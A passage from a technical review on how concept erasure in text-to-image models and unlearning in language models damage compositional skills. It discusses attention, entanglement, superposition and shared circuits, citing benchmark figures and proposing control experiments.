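For the quantization methods in the last four rows, the observed drops are 5 to 13 points larger than predicted, compared with 27 points for ESD. The gap may be smaller partly because the original FLUX.1 model draws both objects 88 percent of the time, so it has much less difficulty with pairs than Stable Diffusion 1.4 has before any edit.

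Weaker guidance is the closer comparison because Stable Diffusion 1.5 is so similar to 1.4. On the probit scale, weaker guidance shifted single objects by 0.49, colors by 0.44, counting by 0.30, two objects by 0.20 and position by 0.12. ESD, by contrast, shifted two objects the most and colors the least. The single-object figure again depends on a score near the ceiling, but the same relative drop from 0.925 would still be a shift of 0.24, slightly more than the shift for two objects. A general weakening of the prompt's influence therefore doesn't reproduce ESD's pattern of shifts.

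Composition can end up better after a drastic change to the weights if the model is then trained. *BitsFusion* compressed Stable Diffusion 1.5 to about two bits per weight and trained the compressed model. At the usual guidance scale, one version scored 50.9 percent on two objects, up from 33.1 percent for the original. Its counting score fell from 38.5 to 33 percent and was lower than the original's at seven of the eight guidance settings tested.

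Fine-tuning on harmless data can also damage counting. Jeong and colleagues trained small additions to Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 captioned pictures designed to test counting or position. Training on the position pictures improved position, but training on the counting pictures made counting worse. ESD, a fine-tuning method, also made counting worse, while UCE, a closed-form method, did not. Comparing two methods is not enough to show that fine-tuning caused the difference.

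Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that continuing to teach a model new objects and subjects after its original training can undermine composition. Their benchmark for such models, *T2I-ConBench*, tests the original composition skills with only the "complex" prompts from T2I-CompBench, so it can't show which skills fail first.

### The missing matched control

*Focus-N-Fix* (2025) comes closest to a fair comparison between a safety edit and a harmless change. It used the same method, DRaFT, to train one version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make less sexualized pictures and another to remove visual flaws such as distorted fingers. Eleven people per prompt compared each new picture with the original model's, on a scale from −1 to 1. The safety version scored −0.146 for how well its pictures matched the prompt, and the version trained to remove flaws scored 0.012.

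This suggests that the safety aim did more harm, but the two tests used different sets of 100 prompts. The safety prompts had led the original model to produce sexualized pictures, so a successful edit had to change those pictures. The safety training also altered pictures more overall. Their structural similarity to the originals was 0.41, compared with 0.55 for the other version (1 means identical).

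*Focus-N-Fix* broke the results down by skill only for the safety versions. The paper's own method changes only the problem area of a picture. DRaFT lost significantly more accuracy than this method on prompts about properties and positioning. It also lost more on "basic" prompts, so the extra damage wasn't limited to structural skills.

None of these studies compares a safety edit, skill by skill, with a harmless change of equal strength. Anand used random noise of matching size as a control for fact edits in a language model. A similar test in Stable Diffusion 1.4 could add noise, quantize the weights or fine-tune on harmless pictures until single-object accuracy fell as much as it does after ESD. If two-object accuracy then fell by about 5 percent instead of 32, the extra loss would have to come from something specific to the safety edit.

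Newer models allow another test because the skills that are hard vary between models. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) introduces a model that scores 0.95 on two objects, 0.85 on position and 0.78 on counting, so position is easier than counting for this model, unlike for Stable Diffusion 1.4. If an edit lowered performance on every task by the same probit shift of 0.2, the counting score would fall by about 8 percent and the position score by about 6 percent. If position instead fell much more than counting, difficulty alone would not explain the result.

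## Attention and binding after an edit

If task difficulty doesn't explain all the damage to structural skills, something about the edits must be breaking binding. Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute this to entanglement in cross-attention. They didn't measure attention in any of their edited models, so the evidence has to come from the mechanism and from other groups' measurements.

### How "wooden" reaches the bench

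Take the prompt "a wooden bench and a bird". Two weight matrices, W_k and W_v, convert each word's vector into a key and a value. The key determines which parts of the picture the word affects, and the value carries what the word contributes there. Each region of the unfinished picture supplies a query. *AdaEraser* (2026) gives the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. For region i and word j, the softmax step gives a share

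aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The words' shares in a region add up to 1, and the region receives a mix of the words' values in those proportions. A word's shares across the whole picture form its attention map. If the maps for "wooden" and "bench" cover the same area, the bench should come out wooden.

The text encoder also does some of the binding. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it processes the prompt from left to right, so the vector for "bench" already contains some information about "wooden". The vector for "bird" does too, so the model can apply the attribute to the wrong object even before an edit.

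The next table uses invented numbers to show what could happen when an edit suppresses "bench". Each cell gives the exponential from the formula, followed by the resulting share as a percentage. The table omits the other words in the prompt.

| Region | "wooden" | "bench" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, before the edit | 4 (40%) | 5 (50%) | 1 (10%) |
| Right, before the edit | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) | 8 (80%) |
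| Left, "bench" suppressed | 4 (80%) | 0 | 1 (20%) |
| Right, "bench" suppressed | 1 (11%) | 0 | 8 (89%) |
| Left, once a bird forms there | 4 (33%) | 0 | 8 (67%) |

Little changes on the right, where "bird" still has eight times the influence of "wooden", because removing one word from a softmax leaves the ratios among the others unchanged. On the left, "wooden" now dominates a region that has lost its object, and the share of "bird", the only remaining noun, has doubled. If a bird begins to form there, the region's query shifts toward "bird". The new bird gets a third of its input from "wooden", compared with a tenth for the original bird.

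Suppressing "bench" is therefore not enough to make the bird wooden. Either the layout also has to change, or the edit has to alter "wooden" or "bird" directly. Layout forms in the early noise-removal steps, so if layout is responsible, an edit applied only after those steps should cause much less leakage. Methods that work on the prompt could easily test this.

Attention maps affect binding in unedited models. *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes SynGen, which pushes each attribute's map toward its noun's map during image generation. On one set of prompts, correct binding rose from 59 to 95 percent, probably in part because missing objects fell from 21 to 3 percent. On a harder set, correct binding rose from 53 to 64 percent even though missing objects hardly changed (37 to 34 percent).

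### Which weights erasure methods change

UCE changes only W_k and W_v. For each of these matrices, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) looks for the new version W that minimizes

Σ ‖Wc − v*‖² over concepts to erase + Σ ‖Wc − W_old c‖² over concepts to keep

where c is a concept's text vector and v* is the output that should replace the erased concept's own. Setting the derivative to zero gives W directly. With a single target c, the solution also shows how far the edit moves the output for any other word w:

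(W − W_old) w = (v* − W_old c) × (cᵀ M⁻¹ w)

M is the sum of ccᵀ over the target and all the kept concepts. The last bracket is a single number that measures how much w overlaps with the target, after allowing for the kept concepts. So "wooden" will move with "bench" if their vectors overlap in a way that the kept concepts don't cover.

FMN is closer to the invented example because it trains the cross-attention layers until the target word's attention scores are near zero, according to *EMMA* (2025).

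*MACE* (2024) also deals with traces of the target in the surrounding words, by mapping their keys to the keys they would have if a general word such as "sky" replaced the target. If the target is "bench" in "a wooden bench and a bird", this would change the key for "bird", which comes after the target, but not the key for "wooden", which comes before it. MACE then trains a small LoRA addition for each target and, as *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) explains, merges the additions with a formula.

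ESD has two versions with the same training objective. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes the other layers. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) recommends ESD-x for artists' names and ESD-u for nudity, because nudity can appear when the prompt doesn't mention it. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also weakened other artists' styles, while ESD-x left them almost unchanged.

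If cross-attention edits cause the binding failures, the methods that make those edits should damage binding most. The last column gives the drop in Komaei Koma and colleagues' T2I-CompBench++ color score, which mostly tests two objects with two colors. This assumes they used ESD-u, the version recommended for removing nudity.

| Method | Weights changed | Drop in color score |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | 2% |
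| RECE | Cross-attention keys and values | 12% |
| FMN | Cross-attention | 15% |
| MACE | Cross-attention keys and values | 26% |
| ESD | Everything except cross-attention | 27% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 52% |

The four methods that edit cross-attention did less damage than the two that probably don't. Part of the difference comes from erasure strength, since FMN removed nudity for only 32 percent of the test prompts. Missing objects also lower the color score. Still, the location of the edited weights is a poor predictor of binding damage.

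The attention maps may have changed even where the cross-attention weights didn't. Queries come from the picture, so an edit to any earlier layer can alter them, and an edited text encoder alters the keys. Komaei Koma and colleagues noticed that AdvUnlearn's model often left out the first object in a prompt. ESD-u also changes self-attention, in which regions of the picture exchange information. *AdaEraser* describes self-attention as controlling the spatial arrangement of a picture, so damage there might disrupt the relative positions of objects without involving the prompt's words. Comparing ESD-x and ESD-u on the same two-object prompts would help separate these possibilities.

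Changing keys may be riskier than changing values. *ConceptSplit* (2025) tested this while teaching Stable Diffusion new objects from a few pictures. Attention normally narrows as noise is removed, but training that changed the keys made the attention maps noisy and disrupted. Training only the values avoided this. UCE edits the key and value matrices with the same formula, so a researcher could edit one at a time and compare the leakage rates.

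### Attention maps in edited image models

Saha and colleagues looked at attention maps after erasure. When they erased "bench", the map for "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird, and the bird came out wooden. In a second example, they erased "couch" and the map for "large" moved to a donut. The invented example can't explain this case, because the couch was still in the picture for "large" to describe. These are individual pictures, and the paper doesn't report how often an attribute's attention moves to the wrong object.

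Among the edited models, failed erasure correlated strongly with how widely attention to the target word spread over the picture. Attention to "horse" or "couch" usually stayed concentrated when an edit removed the object, but scattered into areas such as the background when the object survived. RECE had the lowest rate of surviving targets and a narrow spread.

This is the reverse of the pattern in unedited models. According to earlier work cited by Saha and colleagues, attention in those models is concentrated when the object appears and diffuse when it is missing. Concentrated attention after an edit therefore doesn't mean the model still links the word to its object. The model may now be using the word to draw something else in that spot, such as the concept the method substitutes for the target.

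The correlation concerns the success of the erasure and does not test whether the edit causes damage to binding. It covers attention to the erased noun, whereas a binding error depends on where attention to the attribute goes. If scattered attention caused leakage, methods that leave more targets in place should also leak more. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between target survival and the attribute-leakage rate is 0.6, but with so few methods, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong in either direction about one time in four.

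For the wooden bird, it is also unclear whether a shifted attention map causes the error, results from it, or does both. The picture supplies the queries, so once a bird looks wooden, its region will tend to match the key for "wooden".

### Erasing with binding control

HGSS, the October 2026 method of Dai and colleagues, intervenes in attention directly. It first removes the target from the prompt's vectors. Then, at three of the 50 noise-removal steps (the first, 11th and 21st), it adjusts the vectors to reduce a combined penalty. The part that protects binding is

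L_bind = Σ ρ × KL(A_attribute, A_noun)

A_attribute and A_noun are the attention maps of an attribute and its noun. KL measures how much the two maps differ, and ρ gives more weight to words that are close together in the prompt. A second term makes these maps differ more from those of other words, a third makes the picture look less like the target, and a fourth limits the total change. The extra computation makes generation take about 1.3 times as long.

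Better word selection accounts for most of HGSS's reduction in attribute leakage, and binding control added only about four percentage points to that reduction. Binding control had a clearer effect on concepts the model should keep. Accuracy on those fell from 31 to 21 percent with the new word selection alone and returned to 30 percent with binding control. But binding control weakened erasure in the leakage test, where the share of pictures still showing the target with its attribute rose from 35 to 41 percent.

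Even the four-point drop in leakage may not come from L_bind. L_bind covers only attributes and nouns that should survive the edit, and in the leakage prompts the surviving object usually has no attribute, so L_bind has nothing to act on. The same part of HGSS also replaces the target's vectors with those from a version of the prompt in which the target is blank, and it pulls the surviving words toward their original vectors. Dai and colleagues switched L_bind and these two steps on and off together, so their test can't show which one helped.

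These results show that a prompt edit can remove most targets without raising leakage much, but not that protecting binding prevents the wider structural damage. In a nudity test, detections of exposed body parts fell from 751 to 25, but counting, position and two-object prompts were not tested after that edit. On UnlearnCanvas, erasing an object with HGSS left accuracy on other objects at 94.6 percent, compared with 98.3 percent for the simpler method it extends. HGSS leaves the model's weights unchanged, so these results don't show whether the same control would repair a model whose weights an edit has damaged.

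### How language models keep pairs together

A language model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and is asked "Who loves pie?" has to track which person loves which food. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, or binding ID. The vectors for "Pete" and "jam" carry label 0, and those for "Ann" and "pie" carry label 1. To answer a question about one member of a pair, the model finds the word with the matching label. When the researchers swapped the stored vectors of two attributes, each attribute stayed bound to its original partner, so the model was using the labels rather than the vectors' positions.

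Later work has complicated this picture. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that a small set of directions in the vectors encodes the order in which the pairs appear, and that changing a vector along those directions changes which items the model binds. Then Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order is only one of three mechanisms. Their main experiment uses two texts:

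- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- Alternative: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves.

They ran the model on both texts, then copied its vector at the last word of the alternative text into the run on the original. The new answer shows what the vector contained. If the answer is "jam", the vector held a position (the second pair). If it is "ale", the vector held the name Ann, and if it is "pie", the vector pointed straight to the answer. They call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

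All three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. With 20 pairs, position decided the answer for the first and last pairs but explained only about 20 percent of the behavior in the middle, where the models relied mainly on the other two mechanisms. A simulation combining all three had 95 percent agreement with the models' predictions.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) links the mix of mechanisms to how a model encodes word positions. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies longer texts in which each entity has several relations, and describes something like a grid with a cell for each combination of entity and relation. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) finds that a model doesn't hold a binding in a lasting slot. The trace of an entity's color at later mentions was weak and faded within about 16 sentences of filler,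 so the model appears to go back to the original words when asked a question.

An edit could therefore break binding in several ways. If a model retrieves the pair only when it answers, an edit that disrupts attention then could cause a wrong answer even though the text is still in the model's context. An edit that suppresses the name "Ann" might block the lexical mechanism but leave the positional one working. Errors would then be more common in the middle of a long list than at either end, which would distinguish them from a general loss of ability. None of these studies tested a model before and after a safety edit.

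### Lost focus on the prompt

The closest measurements after unlearning come from Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They deleted each word of a prompt in turn and recorded how much less likely the model's answer became:

contribution of word x = log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | prompt without x)

The words with the largest contributions are the model's key words. The group applied six unlearning methods to three models and checked whether each edited model still relied on roughly the same key words as the original. The table gives the percentage of questions on which it did, averaged over the methods:

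| Removed material | Still answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 69.6 | 35.4 |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| WMDP biology | 24.3 | 18.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on the words that support the right answer. But they calculated each word's contribution to whatever answer each model gave. If the answer to a question about a pay rise changes from 6.5 to 7 percent, the words that support it will usually change too, so the loss of focus could be a result of the wrong answer rather than its cause.

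A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Without changing the edited model's weights, the group added a line telling it to focus on certain key words, and the model recovered 31 to 54 percent of the lost answers on average. The test tried different combinations of words, so the model had several chances to answer and could have guessed correctly on multiple-choice questions such as WMDP's. The recoveries on news and books are harder to explain by luck, and they suggest that the edit made some facts harder to retrieve without deleting them.

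When unlearning went too far, common words also lost their influence on the model's output. One overtrained model produced meaningless output when asked "When did Samuel Paty get killed?" (Paty was a French teacher murdered in 2020). No word in the question contributed to that output, including "When", "did" and "get". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training that penalizes every word in the forget set, relevant or not.

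Losing such words would harm structural skills, since they help establish who did what and what is being asked. But if a model writes a string of dots whatever the prompt, no word will show any contribution, so the measurement describes the collapse without explaining it. Deleting words also doesn't show where attention goes inside the model. Unlearning doesn't have to disturb attention. *SIEVE* (2026) changes attention values to remove knowledge from a model that answers questions about pictures, and reports that the attention maps in the last two layers remain very similar to the original model's.

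### The missing experiment

A direct test would restore the original attention in an edited model and check whether binding returns. With an image model such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, a researcher could run the original and edited versions on "a green banana and a brown dog" from the same starting noise. At every step, the researcher would replace the edited model's cross-attention maps with the original's, leaving its values and other weights unchanged. If the colors returned to the right objects, the edit must have broken binding by redirecting attention. Otherwise, the fault would lie in the values or elsewhere in the network. Maps from an unrelated prompt would serve as a control, because any well-formed map might improve the layout.

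Image-editing methods routinely copy attention maps from one prompt to another, so the tools for this test already exist. No published study appears to have run it on an edited image model.

The nearest equivalent is in language models. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, then restored one kind of component at a time from the original model, five layers at once. Their recovery score is

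1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

where the error is the difference between the edited and original models' scores for the next tokens. A score of 1 means full recovery.

| Component restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| MLP weights that store facts | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3 or 0.4, depending on layer |
| MLP activations in the last few layers | 0.8 or more |
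| Attention outputs and MLP activations | above 0.9 at best |

The edit barely changed the stored facts and mostly affected how the model retrieves them. Attention accounts for a good part of that effect, but the experiment measured the return of forgotten facts, not binding. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) has the same focus. Hong and colleagues also restored attention outputs rather than attention maps. Those outputs can carry the missing fact itself, so a high score doesn't prove that the edited model had been attending to the wrong words.

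A language model test of binding would use two pairs that appear only in the prompt. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a suitable intervention, which averages the model's vectors over many questions about each pair, then subtracts one average and adds the other to see whether the answer switches to the other pair. Running this before and after unlearning would show whether the binding labels still control the answer. If the edited model answered wrongly but the switch still worked, its labels would probably be intact and the fault would lie in another step.

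## Shared circuits, entanglement and superposition

An edit can also harm a skill without misdirecting attention, if the skill depends on the same parts of the model as the removed concept. Shared circuits and superposition are the two more exact accounts of this entanglement, and they lead to different predictions about which abilities an edit will damage.

### Circuits and superposition

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the model has to identify Texas and then Austin, and small groups of neurons handle each step. An edit that suppressed facts about Dallas by damaging the step from Texas to Austin would also cause wrong answers about Houston. If it damaged the step from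 any state to its capital, the model would get Chicago wrong too. Damage to a circuit should therefore affect every task that uses the damaged step, even if the task is not close in meaning to the edit's target.

Superposition means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to represent horses, invoices and the color purple. The most even arrangement is three arrows 120 degrees apart, each with a cosine of −0.5 to the other two. This works as long as the three features rarely occur together, because the rest of the model can then identify which one is present from the direction alone. But an edit that changes the layer's response to horses also changes its response to invoices, by half as much and in the opposite direction. Under superposition, edits should therefore damage concepts unrelated to the target,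 and which concepts are damaged depends largely on chance during training.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so accidental overlaps are much smaller. In a layer with 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01.

### How far a simple edit spreads

Suppose a developer wants the weight matrix W to turn the vector c, which stands for "cat", into a new output v. The smallest change that does this is ROME's update without its correction for common keys. If W′ is the edited matrix, the output for any other input x changes by

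W′x − Wx = (v − Wc) × (c · x) / (c · c)

The first factor is the change the developer wanted for "cat". The second is a number that sets how much of that change x receives. If the vectors for "cat" and x both have length 1, this number is their cosine. If "tiger" has a cosine of 0.8 to "cat", it would receive 80 percent of the change, and if "teapot" has a cosine of 0.1, it would receive 10 percent. Concepts close in meaning tend to have similar vectors, so overlap alone predicts damage to semantic neighbors.

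The formula does not single out counting or binding, so predicting structural damage requires an added premise. One candidate is that the features for structure happen to overlap with the target's. Superposition could cause this overlap, but then the damaged skill should vary with the target, so that one edit impairs position and another impairs counting.

Another candidate is that every prompt contains the same structural component, because every prompt has parts to combine. Write the target and an unrelated prompt as

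c = αs + βt and x = αs + βu

where s is the shared structural part, t and u are the parts specific to each, all three are perpendicular and of length 1, and α² + β² = 1. The cosine between c and x is then α². If α² is 0.5, an edit to "cat" passes on half of its change to every other prompt, however unrelated.

This premise could explain the weak form of the claim about structural skills, but not the strong form. A prompt for a tiger has the same structural part as "cat" and also shares some of the specific part, so the edit would change it more than the unrelated prompt. For structural skills to suffer more than tigers, a change of a given size would have to spoil a two-object picture more easily than a picture of a tiger, which is the explanation based on task difficulty.

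Small accidental overlaps can add up over many edits. If the edits point in random directions, n of them in a layer with d dimensions will shift an unrelated input by about √(n/d) times as much as a single edit shifts its own target. With 10,000 dimensions and 2,500 edits, that is about half as much. Real edits are more alike than random directions, so the true figure is probably higher. This buildup may help explain why language models can keep working after hundreds of inserted facts and then collapse after thousands.

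The same ratio appears when a developer unlearns by further training. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, calculate the least damage that one small training step can do to retained knowledge if it has to raise the loss on the forget set by an amount Q. With g_f and g_r as the gradients for the forget and retain sets, the main term is

Q × (g_f · g_r) / (g_f · g_f)

The full formula subtracts a second term, because part of the step is free to repair retained knowledge. Rearranged, their condition for unavoidable damage is

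cos(g_f, g_r) > √(1 − q²)

where q is the forgetting demanded, as a share of the most that a step of that size could achieve. If q is 0.6, damage is unavoidable only above a cosine of 0.8. If q is 0.1, the threshold is 0.995. By this measure a patient developer could protect even the capital of Spain while removing the capital of France, although the two weight changes had a cosine of 0.84. The result covers one small step at a time and protects only the average loss on the retain set. Knowledge that the retain set doesn't represent gets no such protection.

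### Training models with less entanglement

Related topics differ from unrelated ones in many ways, so greater damage near the target doesn't prove that shared structure caused it. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) chose forget sets of 3,000 pictures for image classifiers, varying how much the classifiers' internal vectors for those pictures were mixed up with the vectors for the remaining pictures. Every unlearning method they tested did worse on the more entangled sets. But the sets contained different pictures, so something else about the pictures could have made them harder to unlearn.

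Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, about 3.7 percent of the text. Medicine, chemistry and earth science counted as adjacent topics, and everything else, from geography to history, formed the retain set.

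The researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. During a special phase of training, biology articles could change only the reserved weights. The researchers switched the reserved part off for a random tenth of the other articles, so the model learned to work without it. They trained the whole model on the remaining articles as usual. The special phase covered the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training in five models, and a sixth model had no special phase.

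The treatment worked as intended. As the special phase grew longer, the models' final-layer vectors for biology articles moved further from those for other articles by all three measures the group used, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 percent.

Wybitul and colleagues then used three unlearning methods, RMU, WGA and WDR, to try to remove biology knowledge from all six models. WGA trains the model to do worse on biology and better on the retain set. WDR trains the model on the retain set while pushing its weights away from their original values. None of the methods used information about which weights were reserved.

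They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which means that the probability of the correct next token had typically fallen by about a third. The table shows how many times greater the damage was in the ordinary model than in the most disentangled ones:

| Method | Retained topics | Adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 | about 4 |
| WDR | 1.3 | slightly above 1 |
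| RMU | about 4 | no clear difference |

The WGA result is the best supported, because the six models separate into the same two clusters as in their vector measurements. The standard errors overlap for WDR. RMU did very little damage to any model, and the model with a 20 percent special phase fared about as well as the most disentangled ones.

This is causal evidence because the researchers set the degree of entanglement themselves. All six models saw the same articles and went through the same unlearning, so neither topic nor method can explain the differences. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than entanglement, most obviously where the biology knowledge was stored. The training pushed that knowledge into about 3 percent of the attention heads and 1.6 percent of the MLP neurons, and knowledge gathered in one place might be easier to remove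 even if it overlapped with other knowledge as much as before.

The experiment concerns domains of knowledge and measures damage by how well a model predicts articles on other topics. That measure combines facts, vocabulary and grammar in one number, so it doesn't show whether entanglement also causes structural damage. Testing the same six models on subject-verb agreement, for instance, before and after unlearning could help answer that question. If shared structure causes structural losses, they should shrink as biology becomes more separate.

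The result is less ambiguous for semantic neighbors. Performance fell more on adjacent topics than on retained topics, partly because adjacent topics are closer to biology and partly because the methods never trained on them. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to address this problem. It first raises the loss on the forget set while protecting less related examples, then limits the harm to closely related ones in a separate phase.

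### A limit on erasing entangled concepts

*How Hard Can It Be?* leaves open the possibility of unlearning a concept without harming neighboring concepts, but *You Can't Have It Both Ways* argues that some of this harm is mathematically unavoidable in image models.

The argument starts from a concept's activation region. Each prompt that makes the model draw a horse gives one point, which is its average cross-attention activation at a chosen layer halfway through generation. The region for "horse" consists of all those points and a margin around them. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of that region that also belongs to other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, κ is an estimated 0.81 for "horse", which overlaps with donkeys, foals and mares, and 0.27 for "castle".

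The theorem says that

γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, γ is the average distance the edit moves other concepts' activations, and L limits how much the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of movement. To stop the model from drawing horses, an edit must move every point in the horse region by some minimum distance. Some donkey points lie in that region, so they move too. If κ is above zero, an edit cannot achieve both perfect erasure (ε = 0) and perfect preservation (γ = 0).

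The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about movement, which covers every prompt whose activation falls in the horse region, including a prompt for a donkey. The original model still draws a donkey from that prompt, so the network must contain other information that distinguishes the two. An edit that used this information could, in principle, move the horse prompts without moving the donkey prompts. The theorem therefore applies best to edits that can't distinguish the two concepts any better than the chosen layer does. The proof also needs a regularity assumption to get from a share of the horse region to a share of the prompts for other concepts.

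A donkey's activation can move some distance and still produce a donkey, so a bound on how far activations move isn't a bound on failed pictures either. The "cat" edit by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, which removed cats and kept 99.6 percent accuracy on neighbors, doesn't contradict the theorem. They counted cats in pictures generated for "cat", while the theorem requires that no prompt produce the target, even an indirect one such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse.

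In the paper's own experiments, thirteen methods erased five targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. The table gives averages for six of the methods. The last two columns are scaled so that the original model scores 100.

| Method | Target removed | Neighbors kept | Unrelated objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4 | 98.0 |
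| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0 | 70.8 |

None of the thirteen methods removed more than 90 percent of the target while keeping more than 80 percent of the neighbors. Three methods designed to protect other concepts, including TRUST and CPE, came closer than most.

STEREO, which trains against prompts that try to bring the target back, erased nearly everything and so allows the cleanest comparison between targets:

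| Erased concept | Estimated κ | Neighbors kept | Average movement of neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 | 75.9 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 | 234.2 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 | 233.4 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 | 240.9 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 | 257.0 |

Erasing "castle" left the model with about a third of its ability to draw fortresses and palaces, erasing "horse" left about a seventh of its ability to draw donkeys and similar animals, and erasing "dog" left almost none of its ability to draw dog's neighbors. The order matches the theorem, but the sizes of the losses don't follow κ closely. From castle to cat, the movement of the neighbors tripled but the neighbor score fell by only 4 points, while from cat to dog the movement grew by a tenth and the score fell by 26 points. This may be partly because STEREO removed only 93 percent of cats.

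Five more targets, including snakes, trees and cars, show the same trend, but more weakly. As κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the average neighbor score over four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8. Estimates of κ also vary with the generation step at which it is measured. For "castle" it is 0.77 at the tenth of 50 steps and 0.27 halfway through, although the ranking of concepts stays nearly the same. Overlap seems to be a useful warning sign of neighbor damage but a poor predictor of its exact size.

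Erasing a concept also damaged its neighbors in FLUX, whose text encoder showed no measurable overlap between concepts. ESD reduced the neighbor score to between 35.6 and 40.5 for three targets, while scores for unrelated objects stayed above 95. Separating concepts in the text vectors is evidently not enough to protect them if they overlap again in the network that generates the image.

All the unrelated prompts in these tests name ordinary objects, so the experiments don't measure structural skills. When TRUST erased "horse", it moved the target's activations by 15.8 units on average, those of its neighbors by 8.8 and those of unrelated concepts by 3.1. Activations for unrelated concepts therefore moved about a fifth as far as the target's, which is roughly what one would expect if every prompt shared some structure. TRUST still preserved 98 percent of the unrelated single-object pictures,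 averaged over the five targets. It might do worse on prompts with two objects and two colors, and running a composition benchmark on the same edited models would be enough to test this.

### Do different tasks use the same circuits?

Shared circuits could explain structural damage if the removed concept and the structural skill depend on the same components. Some components serve many tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives the example of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. They contribute to tasks that have little else in common.

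Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, directly tested how removing one task's circuit affects another task, using six tasks and five language models. Two of the tasks resemble binding. In one, the model reads that two people went somewhere and one of them gave something away, and it has to say who received it. In the other, it has to pick the color that the prompt gave for an object.

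For each task, Li and Subramani ranked attention heads and MLP blocks by their estimated contribution to the right answer and built a circuit from the highest-ranked ones. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks. With one estimation method, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. For most tasks, removing a matching set of random components lowered accuracy less, so the shared components do contribute to performance.

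This is the best available evidence that damage to shared components can impair unrelated tasks, including tasks that involve combining parts. However, the circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, each with thousands of neurons. Zeroing a whole block would probably harm almost anything a model does, even if different tasks use the block differently.

Li and Subramani got a different result when they repeated the test with individual neurons. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on it far more than removing another task's neurons, and the neuron circuits overlapped only for closely related tasks. A crude edit might therefore damage many skills, while an edit confined to the right neurons could spare most of them. However, the right neurons are difficult to choose because those that matter for one example of a task mostly differ from those that matter for another.

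Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found much less sharing in five language models. Circuits for language tasks, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet", were largely separate from circuits for arithmetic. The arithmetic circuit was similar whether a sum used digits or words, but different when the model only had to spell the sum out.

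Two of their tasks are closely related to the idea of a structural skill. In one, the model has to identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and in the other, it has to find the head word of the most deeply nested phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". Both require it to group parts correctly, yet they too used largely separate circuits. If that holds more widely, models can combine parts "whatever the parts are", but they have no single mechanism for doing so. An edit could then damage one structural skill and spare another, as Merullo and colleagues' removal of memorized text did with counting and color matching.

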